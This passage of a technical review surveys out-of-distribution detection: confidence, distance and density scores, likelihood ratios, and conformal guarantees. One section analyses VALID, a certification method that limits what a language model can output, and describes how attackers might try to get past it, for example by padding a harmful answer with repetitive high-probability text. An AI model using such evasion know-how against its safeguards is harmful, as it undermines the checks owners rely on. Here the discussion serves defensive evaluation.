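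Sun and colleagues compared the two distances on the same CIFAR-10 network, again accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 images. On average, the nearest-neighbour score accepted 29.2% of out-of-distribution images and the Mahalanobis score 37.9%. The Mahalanobis score did better on house numbers, accepting 9.2% compared with 28.0% for nearest neighbours, but much worse on photographs of places, accepting 83.5% compared with 47.8%. The nearest-neighbour score requires storing features from the training set, but on ImageNet a random 1% of the training images worked almost as well as all of them.

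### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common kind of network becomes more confident, rather than less, as inputs get further from its training data. These networks are built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

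A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. As any input x is multiplied by a growing number α, it therefore eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the gap between the top logit and the rest grows without limit, and the top probability approaches 1.

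Suppose the logits in that last region are 0.3α, 0.2α and 0.1α. At α = 10 the top probability is 67%, and at α = 100 it is above 99.99%. Temperature scaling only raises the α at which this happens. Energy falls from −3.4 to −30, which also makes the more distant input look more familiar. The Mahalanobis distance usually rises, because the features keep moving away from the class means. The nearest-neighbour score loses this advantage when it scales features to length 1.

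The proof applies directly to a specialist whose inputs have no upper limit, such as a model of laboratory results that receives a value in the wrong unit. It does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are limited to a fixed range, but Hein and colleagues found similar behaviour in image classifiers. They scaled up random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. After they clipped the pixels to the valid range, each of four classifiers was still over 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

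The problem comes from the architecture. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far from those examples. They found no equivalent guarantee for ordinary deep networks.

### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task. The recipe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) uses five, all trained on the full dataset but with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. The system averages their probabilities to get its answer. The disagreement score is

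Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄),

where p_m is the prediction of network m, p̄ is the average prediction, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

Disagreement between networks can distinguish inputs that have the same average prediction. If two networks both give two classes probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), the disagreement is 0. If one gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the average is still (0.5, 0.5), but the disagreement is 0.74. The first pattern suggests an ambiguous input, such as a slide that could show either of two tissues, while the second suggests an input whose class the training data did not determine. Disagreement may also reveal inputs far from the training data, where each ReLU network is nearly certain, but not necessarily of the same class.

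In one of the founding experiments, an ensemble of networks learned handwritten digits and then received images of letters. The networks' averaged predictions became less certain as the ensemble grew. They agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Training on digits would not have taught any of them to tell the two apart, so adding more networks trained on the same digits would probably not help.

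Disagreement also tends to shrink as the training set grows, because more data leave less room for the networks to differ. Li and colleagues showed a related effect with a method that estimates uncertainty over the weights of a network's last layer. As they added training images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, that uncertainty shrank and the method got worse at detecting other objects. A specialist trained on plenty of in-scope data may therefore gain less from this kind of score than one trained on little.

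### Training on outliers

All the scores so far can work without any foreign examples. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, adds foreign examples, called outliers, to the training. The network still learns to classify the in-distribution examples, but it also learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it receives an outlier. The training loss is

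average of −log p(correct class) over in-distribution examples + λ · average of −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k over outliers,

where λ sets the weight of the second part. With three classes, an outlier that gets probabilities of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) adds a penalty of 3.08, and one that gets a third for each class adds 1.10, the minimum. The gate can then use the maximum softmax probability as before.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from a huge collection of small web images, after removing any that also appeared in CIFAR. With the detector set to catch 95% of out-of-distribution images, the share of in-distribution images it wrongly rejected fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. The out-of-distribution test images came from other collections, so the network had learned something more general than how to recognise its training outliers. Training a house-number classifier with natural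 photographs as outliers even improved its detection of emojis.

The method needs outliers that are realistic, varied and outside the specialist's scope. Hendrycks and colleagues found that about 50,000 outliers worked nearly as well as the full collection, but that variety mattered a great deal. Detection hardly improved when they used CIFAR-10's ten classes as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier. If outliers are too easy to recognise, the network may learn a superficial cue that separates them from the training data. For example, if the owner of a slide classifier took outliers from the web, the network might learn to detect image compression. In experiments with text, detection improved significantly when Hendrycks and colleagues first made the outlier sentences look more like the training text.

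Evidence on artificial outliers is mixed. When Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to training images, the network memorised the noise pattern and did not get better at detecting new kinds of outliers. Hein and colleagues had more success with blurred random noise and images with shuffled pixels. Their CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.98 on house numbers but stayed at about 0.85 on CIFAR-100, whose images look much more like CIFAR-10's. Artificial noise seems to help detect some kinds of outliers but not others.

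A theoretical result helps explain why training on outliers can miss foreign inputs of other kinds. Liu and colleagues proposed a version that trains the network to keep the energy of in-distribution inputs below a value m_in and the energy of outliers above a value m_out. This cut the share of foreign images accepted in their CIFAR-10 test from 33.0% to 3.3%. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of this training is

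E(x) = m_out − p(in | x) · (m_out − m_in),

where p(in | x) is the probability that x came from the training data rather than from the outliers. The ideal detector is therefore equivalent to a classifier that separates those two datasets. For an input unlike anything in either, the training places no direct constraint on the answer.

Li and colleagues give a simple example using a related method, which adds an output class for foreign inputs. They trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the added class. It recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. They also found that outlier exposure with natural images did not help a CIFAR-10 classifier catch handwritten digits. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%, which is a large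 loss for a specialist model that needs to cope with a new camera or scanner.

### What each score assumes about foreign inputs

Scores often rest on unstated assumptions, but Sun and colleagues state theirs. They prove that the nearest-neighbour rule matches the best possible rule if foreign inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere in feature space where training examples are sparse. Real foreign inputs may not be spread out this way, since an unseen tissue type could fall entirely within a region where a known type is common.

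| Method | What it measures | What it assumes about foreign inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | How strongly the network favours one known class over the others | No single class clearly wins |
| Energy | The overall level of the logits, mostly set by the largest | They produce lower logits than familiar inputs |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance to the nearest class mean, relative to normal variation | They lie outside the cloud around every class mean |
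| Nearest-neighbour distance | Distance to the k-th closest training example | They lie where training examples are sparse |
| Ensemble disagreement | How much separately trained networks differ | The training data leave their labels unsettled |
| Outlier exposure | Whether the input looks more like the training data or the outliers | They resemble the outliers the owner collected |

None of these scores directly measures whether an input came from the training distribution, which is why Li and colleagues argue that they answer the wrong question. The softmax probability, the energy and the two distances can also fail when they are computed only from the last layer's features. If the network gives an unseen tissue type the same features as a known one, all four scores are the same for both, and no threshold can separate them.

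## Density models, likelihood ratios and certified limits on output

A density model learns from unlabeled inputs instead of relying on the features a classifier happened to learn. It estimates how concentrated the training distribution is around each possible input, and the system refuses any input with a low estimated density. Christopher Bishop suggested this check for neural networks in 1994. It sounds reasonable because a density must integrate to one over all possible inputs, so when training raises it on the training examples, little should be left for anything else.

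In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that a density check can fail badly. They trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10. A flow turns an image into noise through reversible steps, which lets it compute the image's exact density under the model. They reported results in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more likely image. CIFAR-10 test pictures averaged 3.464 bits and photographs of house numbers averaged 2.389. Over 3,072 pixel values, that gap makes the density of a house-number photograph about 2^3,300 times higher than that of a CIFAR-10 picture. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing, at 1.833 bits compared with 2.958.

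Two other kinds of density model had the same problem, and averaging five separately trained Glow models did not help. The failure runs in only one direction, though, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher density than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the spread of the pixel values. The two datasets have roughly the same average image, but the house numbers vary less around it, so they fall near the centre of the region that CIFAR-10 covers. Their mathematical argument is an approximation and applies only to a simplified version of Glow. It implies that moving an image's pixels towards mid-grey should raise its density, and when they tested this, it did. Images of a single colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits. If a density model of tissue slides behaved the same way, it would score a blank slide as more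 familiar than any tissue.

### Typical sets

Nearly all samples from a high-dimensional distribution can lie far from the point where its density is highest. For example, a Gaussian with 1,000 independent dimensions, each with mean zero and standard deviation 1, has its highest density at zero. A sample's squared distance from zero is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so it is about 1,000, and the distance is about √1000 ≈ 31.6. Nearly all samples lie between 29 and 34 from zero. The density at zero is about 10^217 times the density at distance 31.6, but the region near zero has so little volume that samples practically never fall there.

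Suppose the foreign inputs are also Gaussian with mean zero, but with a standard deviation of 0.5. They lie about 15.8 from the centre, where the first Gaussian almost never produces samples. Yet their density under the first Gaussian is about e^375 times that of its own samples, so a detector that rejects only inputs below a density threshold would accept all of them.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose checking whether the density is normal rather than whether it is high. The typical set of a distribution contains the inputs whose negative log density is close to its average value, the entropy H. For a single input, the test refuses when

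|−log p(x) − H| > ε.

The owner estimates H by averaging −log p(x) over the training examples, and sets ε using held-out examples. In the Gaussian example, the test rejects inputs that are too close to the centre or too far from it. The test detected foreign images in several cases where a plain density threshold had failed, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between kinds of density model.

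The test cannot detect a foreign input whose density is typical of real samples. In the Gaussian example, the point (31.6, 0, 0, …, 0) passes because it is at the typical distance from the mean, although a real sample would essentially never have one coordinate 31.6 standard deviations from the mean. The test is more reliable on a batch of inputs that are all familiar or all foreign, but a gate usually has to accept or reject inputs one at a time.

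### Errors in the density model

If typical sets are the right explanation, the density models may be accurate and only the test is wrong. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) takes roughly this view. It generalises the typical-set test and finds that the generalised version works well on the standard comparisons, so the earlier failures do not necessarily mean that the models were badly calibrated.

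Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to errors in the models' density estimates. The typical-set explanation requires that the true CIFAR-10 distribution can produce house numbers, though very rarely. They find it more plausible that it would never produce one. In that case the true density of a house number is zero, and a model that gives it a high density is wrong. They admit that nobody can test this assumption.

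They also argue that using the typical set to decide what counts as foreign is arbitrary. Consider strings of 100 digits in which each digit is independently 1 with probability 75%, and 0 otherwise. Typical strings have about 75 ones, so the string of 100 ones is not typical, although it is the most probable string. Replacing one typical string in the set with the all-ones string would keep the set the same size and make it slightly more probable, but the removed string would then count as foreign even though it is ordinary.

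A model can make this kind of error and still score very well on the usual measures. Suppose the training distribution covers a million images with equal probability, and the model wrongly assigns 0.01% of the probability evenly to 100 foreign images. Each foreign image then has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than any real one. Yet the model generates a foreign image only once in 10,000 samples on average, and its average log-likelihood on real images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8156. This would explain how Glow could rate house numbers so highly without ever seeming to generate them.

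Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, trace the error to what flows learn. In each layer of flows like Glow, half the pixels stay as they are, and a small network uses them to compute a shift t and a scale s for the other half:

new value = (old value + t) · exp(s).

A larger s adds to the image's log density, but it also makes the new values larger, which lowers the density unless old value + t is close to zero. So the flow gains most when −t accurately predicts the pixels hidden from the network. If the hidden and visible pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern, the network can predict each hidden pixel from its neighbours, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in almost any image. A flow trained on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits very well, and so gave the digits a high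 density.

Hiding half of the image in one block did not prevent this. When the layers alternately hid the top and bottom halves, the first layer predicted badly but encoded information about one half in the other. Later layers used that information to reconstruct digits they had never trained on.

These flows can tell the datasets apart, but ordinary training does not lead them to do so. When Kirichenko and colleagues explicitly trained flows to give one dataset a high density and another a low one, the flows learned to do it. Zhang and colleagues got the same result with a different kind of density model, whose likelihoods on familiar images stayed high. Kirichenko and colleagues also improved detection without foreign examples, by limiting the capacity of the small networks or by training the flow on high-level image features instead of pixels.

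I find the estimation-error account more convincing for datasets as different as CIFAR-10 and house numbers, mainly because it comes with a mechanism.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no detection score, even one that uses the true density, works against every foreign distribution, so better density models would not make density a general test. For example, foreign samples can be made by moving each sample from a two-dimensional Gaussian onto a diagonal line through the centre, keeping its distance from the centre the same. Their densities under the Gaussian are distributed exactly as before, so a density score has an AUROC of 0.5.

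### Perfect densities

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a deeper objection, which is that density depends on how someone chose to write the data down. If an invertible function f changes the representation, the density becomes

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

in one dimension. Stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises the density, although nothing about the underlying objects has changed.

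Suppose a machine cuts squares with sides between 0 and 1, and the side x has density 2x. The same squares look quite different depending on what the owner records:

| Recorded quantity | Density for a square of side 0.1 | Density for a square of side 0.9 | Which looks more foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side, x | 0.2 | 1.8 | The small square |
| Area, x² | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Area squared, x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | The large square |

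All three densities are correct. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak conditions, any continuous distribution becomes uniform under some change of representation, as it does here when we use the area. Every input then has the same density, so neither a density threshold nor a typical-set test can reject anything. Other changes of representation can rank the inputs by density in any order. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a density test always relies on an assumption about which representation is right, and that its users seldom state this assumption.

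Zhang and colleagues reply that changing the representation cannot bring an impossible input into the support. If the true density of a handwritten digit among tissue slides is zero, it is zero in any coordinates, and a perfect model would detect it. That seems right, but it helps only if the model is perfect. A flow like Glow gives every image positive density, so its owner still has to choose a cutoff. An owner who has the program that generated the training data can sometimes compute the true probability instead.

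Improving a density model does not reliably improve detection either. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and foreign ones are Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect density model of the familiar inputs has an AUROC of about 0.86, because it scores −2 and 2 as equally unusual. A model that wrongly puts the mean far below zero has an AUROC of about 0.92, the best possible, because it scores higher values as more unusual. In their experiments, larger flows that fitted photographs of faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 pictures. A diffusion transformer, a much newer kind of image generator, also failed when they used its training loss as the score.

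### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio is the best score for separating foreign inputs from familiar ones. It does not depend on how the inputs are represented, because the factor |f′(x)| appears in both densities and cancels. But the owner rarely knows the foreign distribution and has to substitute something for it.

Ren, Liu and colleagues proposed a substitute in 2019. In their explanation, background statistics dominate an image's likelihood, so a foreign image with an easy background can score well whatever it shows. They train a second density model of the same kind on perturbed copies of the training data, which keep much of the background but lose much of the content. The score is

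log p(x) − log p_background(x),

and a low value counts as foreign. Suppose a familiar image gets −1,200 from the main model and −1,000 from the background model, and a foreign image gets −900 and −600. The foreign image has the higher likelihood, but after the subtraction it scores −300 and the familiar one −200, so the ranking is correct.

The repair can break cases that already worked. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares several scores for a density model trained on pictures of clothing. One of them replaces the background model with a measure of how complex the image is, as Serrà and colleagues had proposed. The AUROCs include these:

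| Foreign images | Plain likelihood | Background ratio | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Handwritten Japanese characters | 0.630 | 0.967 | 0.629 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.905 |
| House numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

Dividing by the background model's likelihood fixes the detection of handwritten digits but leaves detection of house numbers barely above chance. The complexity correction does well on both but fails on noise. These failures are expected from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, since a likelihood ratio is optimal only for the foreign distribution used in it. An owner who does not know what foreign inputs to expect has no good way to choose between these scores.

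### VALID: a limit on what a model can output

The same kind of ratio can give a guarantee if the system applies it to outputs. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) presents VALID, a method for keeping a language model on one topic. A capable general model, L, writes the answers. A small guide model, G, is trained from scratch only on text from the specialist's domain.

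When a user sends a prompt x, L writes an answer y of N tokens (words or pieces of words). VALID releases the answer if

log₂ [L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ kN,

where L(y|x) is the probability that L writes y in reply to x, G(y) is the probability that G writes y with no prompt at all, and k is a threshold that the owner chooses. If the answer fails, L tries again, up to T times in total, and then the system abstains. VALID leaves L itself unchanged, with all its abilities.

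The threshold grows with N because the ratio does. If L gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.1 and G gives each 0.05, the ratio doubles with every token, and any long enough in-domain answer would exceed a fixed threshold and be refused.

The guarantee takes only a few steps to prove. On a single attempt, the system outputs y only if L writes it and it passes the check. If y passes, the rule can be rearranged to L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y). If it does not pass, the system never outputs it. Either way, the probability of y on one attempt is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). With up to T attempts, the probability is at most T times that, so the whole system M satisfies

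M(y|x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side. The limit therefore holds for every possible prompt, including any jailbreak that someone invents later.

In an example with k = 2, T = 1 and 20-token answers, L gives every token a probability of 0.1, so a whole answer has probability 10^−20. For an in-domain answer, G gives each token 0.05, and the limit is (4 × 0.05)^20, or about 10^−14. L's probability is below this limit, so VALID accepts the answer. For an off-topic answer, G gives each token 0.01, and the limit is (4 × 0.01)^20, or about 10^−28. L's probability is far above this limit, so VALID rejects the answer.

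Suppose VALID refuses the sentence "The cow drinks milk" as a reply to a question about what cows drink. If an attacker tells L to repeat the sentence word for word, L becomes more likely to write it, which raises the ratio and guarantees another refusal. The sentence can pass only if the prompt makes L very unlikely to write it.

The limit holds even if G is an inaccurate density model, but a poor G makes it less useful, because the system refuses good answers or the limit is loose on bad ones. Text consists of discrete tokens, so L and G give probabilities rather than densities, and the objection about coordinates does not apply.

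### What the certificate covers

Nobody can list every forbidden answer, so Emde and colleagues collect a finite sample of them, compute the limit for each and report the largest, ε. A certificate of ε = 10^−5 means that no prompt can make the system produce any particular answer in that sample with a probability above 10^−5. A forbidden answer outside the sample has its own limit, which could be higher.

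ε limits the probability of each forbidden answer separately, not the total probability of getting a forbidden answer. If a million different wordings of the same tax-fraud advice each had a limit of 10^−5, their limits would add up to 10, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The practical meaning of the limit on a single answer also depends on traffic. A system that handles 10 requests a second handles about 315 million a year. If every request were an attack, a certificate of 10^−5 would allow a given forbidden answer about 3,150 times a year on average, and a certificate of 10^−9 would allow it about once every three years.

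Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three domains:

| Domain | Capable model L | Size of guide model G | Forbidden sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2b, fine-tuned on the plays | 33.7 million parameters | Film reviews, other general text and an old Bible |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2b, fine-tuned on the news | 109.3 million | Other news topics and the text used for Shakespeare |
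| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Answers to non-medical questions from SQuAD |

With k set to refuse 10% of in-domain answers, 95% of the forbidden answers in each domain had a limit below 10^−10. The certificate is much weaker because it depends on the worst answer in the sample. In the medical domain, a certificate of 10^−5 with one attempt per prompt came with a false rejection rate of 15%.

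The paper measures the effect on usefulness with PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research. A question counts as correct only if Llama picks the right option and VALID accepts the benchmark's own written answer. Llama alone scores 73.4%. The score falls to 66.7% with a certificate of 10^−5 and to 47.7% with one of 10^−10, so the stricter certificate removes about a third of the correct answers.

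PubMedQA is also the dataset G was trained on. On medical and related questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, the score was only 37.1% at ε = 1 and 14.1% at ε = 10^−10. The limit at ε = 1 guarantees nothing, because no probability exceeds 1. G gave many of these answers a low probability even though they were within the intended scope. Emde and colleagues expect training G on MMLU-style questions to help. Without such training, a guide model trained on one source may refuse much legitimate work from another.

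The check also separates answers less cleanly when Llama writes them. For answers taken from the datasets, one threshold refused 99% of the off-topic answers and 1% of the medical ones. For answers that Llama generated, Emde and colleagues report the ratio of Llama's probability to VALID's limit, and an answer passes when this ratio is at most 1. At a threshold that refused 1% of medical answers, the median ratio for off-topic answers was 10^−10, which implies that more than half of them passed. At a threshold that refused 10% of medical answers, at least a tenth of the off-topic answers still passed.

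Allowing L five attempts roughly halved false rejections at most thresholds and made the limit only five times looser. Extra attempts help only if L's answers vary between attempts. Training the medical guide model took only about two hours on eight H100 chips. A version with 27 million parameters gave much weaker limits, but one with 60 million did about as well as the full 184-million-parameter model on some measures.

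### Answers without questions

G does not take the prompt as input, so an attacker cannot use the prompt to manipulate it. This also means VALID evaluates each answer without the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot. "Once a year" is a good answer to how often a tax report is due, so G should give it a fairly high probability. The same answer may therefore pass when a user asks how often to shower. They suggest fine-tuning L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, so that "shower" appears in the text that G checks.

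Their medical results are weak evidence of how common this problem is, because they removed SQuAD answers that could also have been medical, such as "10 million people every year", and concentrated on answers of at least 10 tokens. That is reasonable for testing whether VALID can recognise clearly off-topic text, but short and ambiguous answers are the most likely to get through.

VALID can also let dangerous medical advice through as long as it sounds medical, because G is too small to distinguish reliably between two similar medical sentences with opposite meanings. And G can share a weakness of image density models. In the news experiment, the text with the highest probability under both models included meaningless repetition, such as "Nanaimo British Columbia" over and over, much as blank images had the highest density under Glow. Emde and colleagues therefore reported the 99.99th percentile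 of the likelihoods for that domain instead of the maximum. An attacker could try to make L include this kind of text in a harmful answer to raise the answer's probability under G. The limit would still hold for the combined answer, but it would be looser than for the harmful part alone.

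## Conformal methods and what they guarantee

VALID limits what a model can output. Conformal methods, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, can instead limit how often a gate refuses in-scope inputs. The owner picks a rate, such as 5%, and the gate refuses in-scope inputs no more often than that on average. This guarantee holds for any detection score, good or bad.

The owner needs a calibration set, a sample of in-scope inputs not used in training. The guarantee assumes that the calibration inputs and a new in-scope input are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. This holds for independent draws from one distribution. It fails when ninety-nine slides from one patient are followed by one from another, because the second patient's slide always comes last. Robots raise the same problem, since consecutive moments of one run resemble each other.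 *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore calibrates its failure detector on whole runs rather than single moments.

### The conformal p-value

Suppose that a higher score means a more foreign input, and that the owner has n calibration scores. The conformal p-value of a new input is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

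If 2 of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's score, the p-value is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. A gate that refuses inputs with a p-value of 0.05 or less would refuse this one.

Such a gate refuses at most 5% of in-scope inputs because a new in-scope input is exchangeable with the 99 calibration inputs, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The p-value is 0.05 or less only if the score is among the top five, which has a probability of 5/100. Ties can only raise the p-value, so they do not break the bound. With n calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a gate with fewer than 19 scores can never refuse anything at the 5% level.

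The proof does not mention out-of-scope inputs, and nothing in it limits false acceptance. Even a random number works as a score. Here are three scores at the 5% level, for 10,000 inputs of which 200 are out of scope:

| Score | In-scope inputs refused | Out-of-scope inputs refused | Out-of-scope inputs answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that catches 60% of foreign inputs | 490 | 120 | 80 |
| A random number | 490 | 10 | 190 |
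| One that rates every foreign input as very familiar | 490 | 0 | 200 |

All three gates have the same guarantee. The last row is plausible, since Glow assigned a higher density to images of house numbers than to the images it was trained on.

### Averages and the detector an owner actually has

The original version of conformal anomaly detection recomputes all the scores each time a new input arrives. Laxhammar and Falkman made the method practical in 2015 with inductive conformal anomaly detection. The owner splits the in-scope data in two, builds the score on one part and computes the calibration scores once on the other. The split matters because a model usually scores its own training examples as more familiar than new inputs of the same kind. If the owner calibrated on the training examples, the gate would refuse too many in-scope inputs.

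The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the owner might have drawn, but a deployed detector has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the distribution of a single detector's false rejection rate. If the scores have no ties, it is Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where n is the number of calibration scores and ℓ is (n + 1) times the chosen level, rounded down. With 99 calibration scores and a 5% level, this is Beta(5, 95). Its mean is 5%, but about one calibration set in eleven gives a detector that refuses more than 8% of in-scope inputs, and about one in forty gives one that refuses more than 10%. With 1,999 scores, the standard deviation falls from 2.2 percentage points to 0.5.

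More calibration data narrows the spread, but roughly half of all calibration sets still give a rate above the target. An owner who wants a guarantee about one detector has to use a stricter threshold. With 999 calibration scores, refusing only when p is 0.039 or less gives 95% confidence that the detector's false rejection rate is at most 5%. Bates and colleagues adjust every p-value so that the guarantee holds at all thresholds at once, with a chosen confidence. With 1,000 calibration scores and 90% confidence, one version of the adjustment turns a p-value of 0.025 into 0.038. Because the adjusted p-values are larger, the detector refuses fewer inputs and lets more foreign ones through.

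The 5% is also an average over in-scope inputs, and the gate's false alarms fall on the unusual ones. In *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet*, Sasli, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a specialist that sorts the spectra of supernovae and other changing objects in the sky into seven classes. They ranked in-distribution spectra by anomaly score and divided them into fifths. At the 5% level, the detector raised no false alarms in the four most ordinary fifths but wrongly flagged about 25% of the most unusual fifth.

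### Many inputs and several gates

A deployed gate compares all its inputs with the same calibration set, so the p-values are not independent. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input looks more foreign than it should. The p-values of any two in-scope inputs are only slightly correlated (Bates and colleagues give the correlation as 1/(n + 2), where n is the size of the calibration set), but the effect adds up over a large batch. Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values, can check whether a batch contains any foreign inputs. For a batch three times the size of a large calibration set, Bates and colleagues show that the test raises a false alarm about 20.5% of the time at a nominal 5%. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, the rate is above 71%.

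The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still limits the false discovery rate under this dependence. Here that rate is the expected share of refusals that are mistaken, which is often what an owner cares about when out-of-scope inputs are rare. The procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most rα/m, and refuses the r inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate is then at most α, again on average over calibration sets. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the share itself rather than its average, with no restriction on where the out-of-scope inputs come from.

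The procedure needs a score that separates in-scope from out-of-scope inputs well. Suppose α is 10% and 200 of 10,000 inputs are out of scope. The procedure can refuse 133 inputs only if each has a p-value of 0.00133 or less. About 13 in-scope inputs would fall below that threshold, so the other 120 refusals would have to be out-of-scope inputs. The score must therefore rank 120 out-of-scope inputs above all but one in 750 of the in-scope inputs, and the owner needs at least 750 or so calibration scores to measure this. The gate in the table caught 120 out-of-scope inputs only by also refusing 490 in-scope ones. With a score like that, the procedure would refuse far fewer inputs, perhaps none, and the out-of-scope inputs would get through.

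An owner who chains several gates also has to add up their false alarm rates. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) notes that conformal calibration controls false alarms for each detector separately, not for a combination. Two gates that each refuse 5% of in-scope inputs can together refuse up to 10%.

### Prediction sets

Conformal methods are better known for prediction sets, in which a classifier returns several possible labels instead of one. The owner gives each calibration example the score 1 − p(correct label), where p is the softmax probability. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. The set for a new input contains every label whose score is at or below the cutoff. By the same ranking argument as before, it contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. (Researchers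 call this rate "coverage", but it has nothing to do with the share of inputs answered.)

Suppose the cutoff for the colon classifier is 0.8, so that the set includes every tissue type with a probability of at least 0.2. A slide with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30 for its top two types gets both labels. If the network is shown a handwritten digit and gives one type a probability of 0.97, the set contains only that type. The guarantee does not hold for the digit, because no set of tissue types can contain the right answer, even though the single label suggests certainty.

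Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* with the example of a chest X-ray classifier given a photograph of a corgi. An empty or very large prediction set would warn the user, but a set containing only "tuberculosis" would mislead. They multiply each label's score by a factor that shrinks as the input's energy rises, so more labels fall below the cutoff when an input looks unfamiliar. Sets for foreign images grew on average, and the guarantee for familiar inputs still holds. However, this warning depends on foreign images having high energy, and they often do not.

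Sasli and colleagues found that the size of a prediction set did little to distinguish out-of-distribution spectra from in-distribution ones. They tested their classifier on 289 spectra from 11 kinds of object that they had excluded from training. At the 90% level, 89% of the in-distribution spectra got a set with one label, and so did 77.5% of the out-of-distribution spectra. At the 95% level, the out-of-distribution sets were somewhat larger on average (1.82 labels compared with 1.37), and at the 80% level, 40% of them were empty.

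One of the foreign spectra came from a blazar, a galaxy with a jet pointed at Earth. All six networks in the ensemble classified it as a cataclysmic variable, a kind of double star, with an average probability of 92.7%. The 95% prediction set contained only that label. A separate conformal test on an anomaly score, which combined 16 measures, gave the spectrum a p-value of 0.046 and flagged it. An owner who wants both a set of labels and a check that the input is in scope therefore needs two tests, and how well the second works depends on its anomaly score.

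Sasli and colleagues also wrongly treat one minus the p-value as the probability that the classifier's label is wrong. The p-values of in-distribution spectra were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so one minus the p-value averages about 50%, but the classifier was wrong on only 13% of such spectra. A p-value of 0.03 means that 3% of in-distribution inputs would look at least this unusual. The chance that the input is out-of-distribution also depends on how common such inputs are.

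*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) extends prediction sets to inputs whose correct label may not be among the known ones. The method still requires exchangeability, so it suits a rare species that the sample missed, but not an image of a digit among tissue slides.

### Polysemantic Dropout

In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) designed a conformal detector for specialist language models. They tested it on two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2: EYE-LLaMA, which answers questions about eye medicine, and MentaLLaMA, which analyses social media posts for signs of mental illness.

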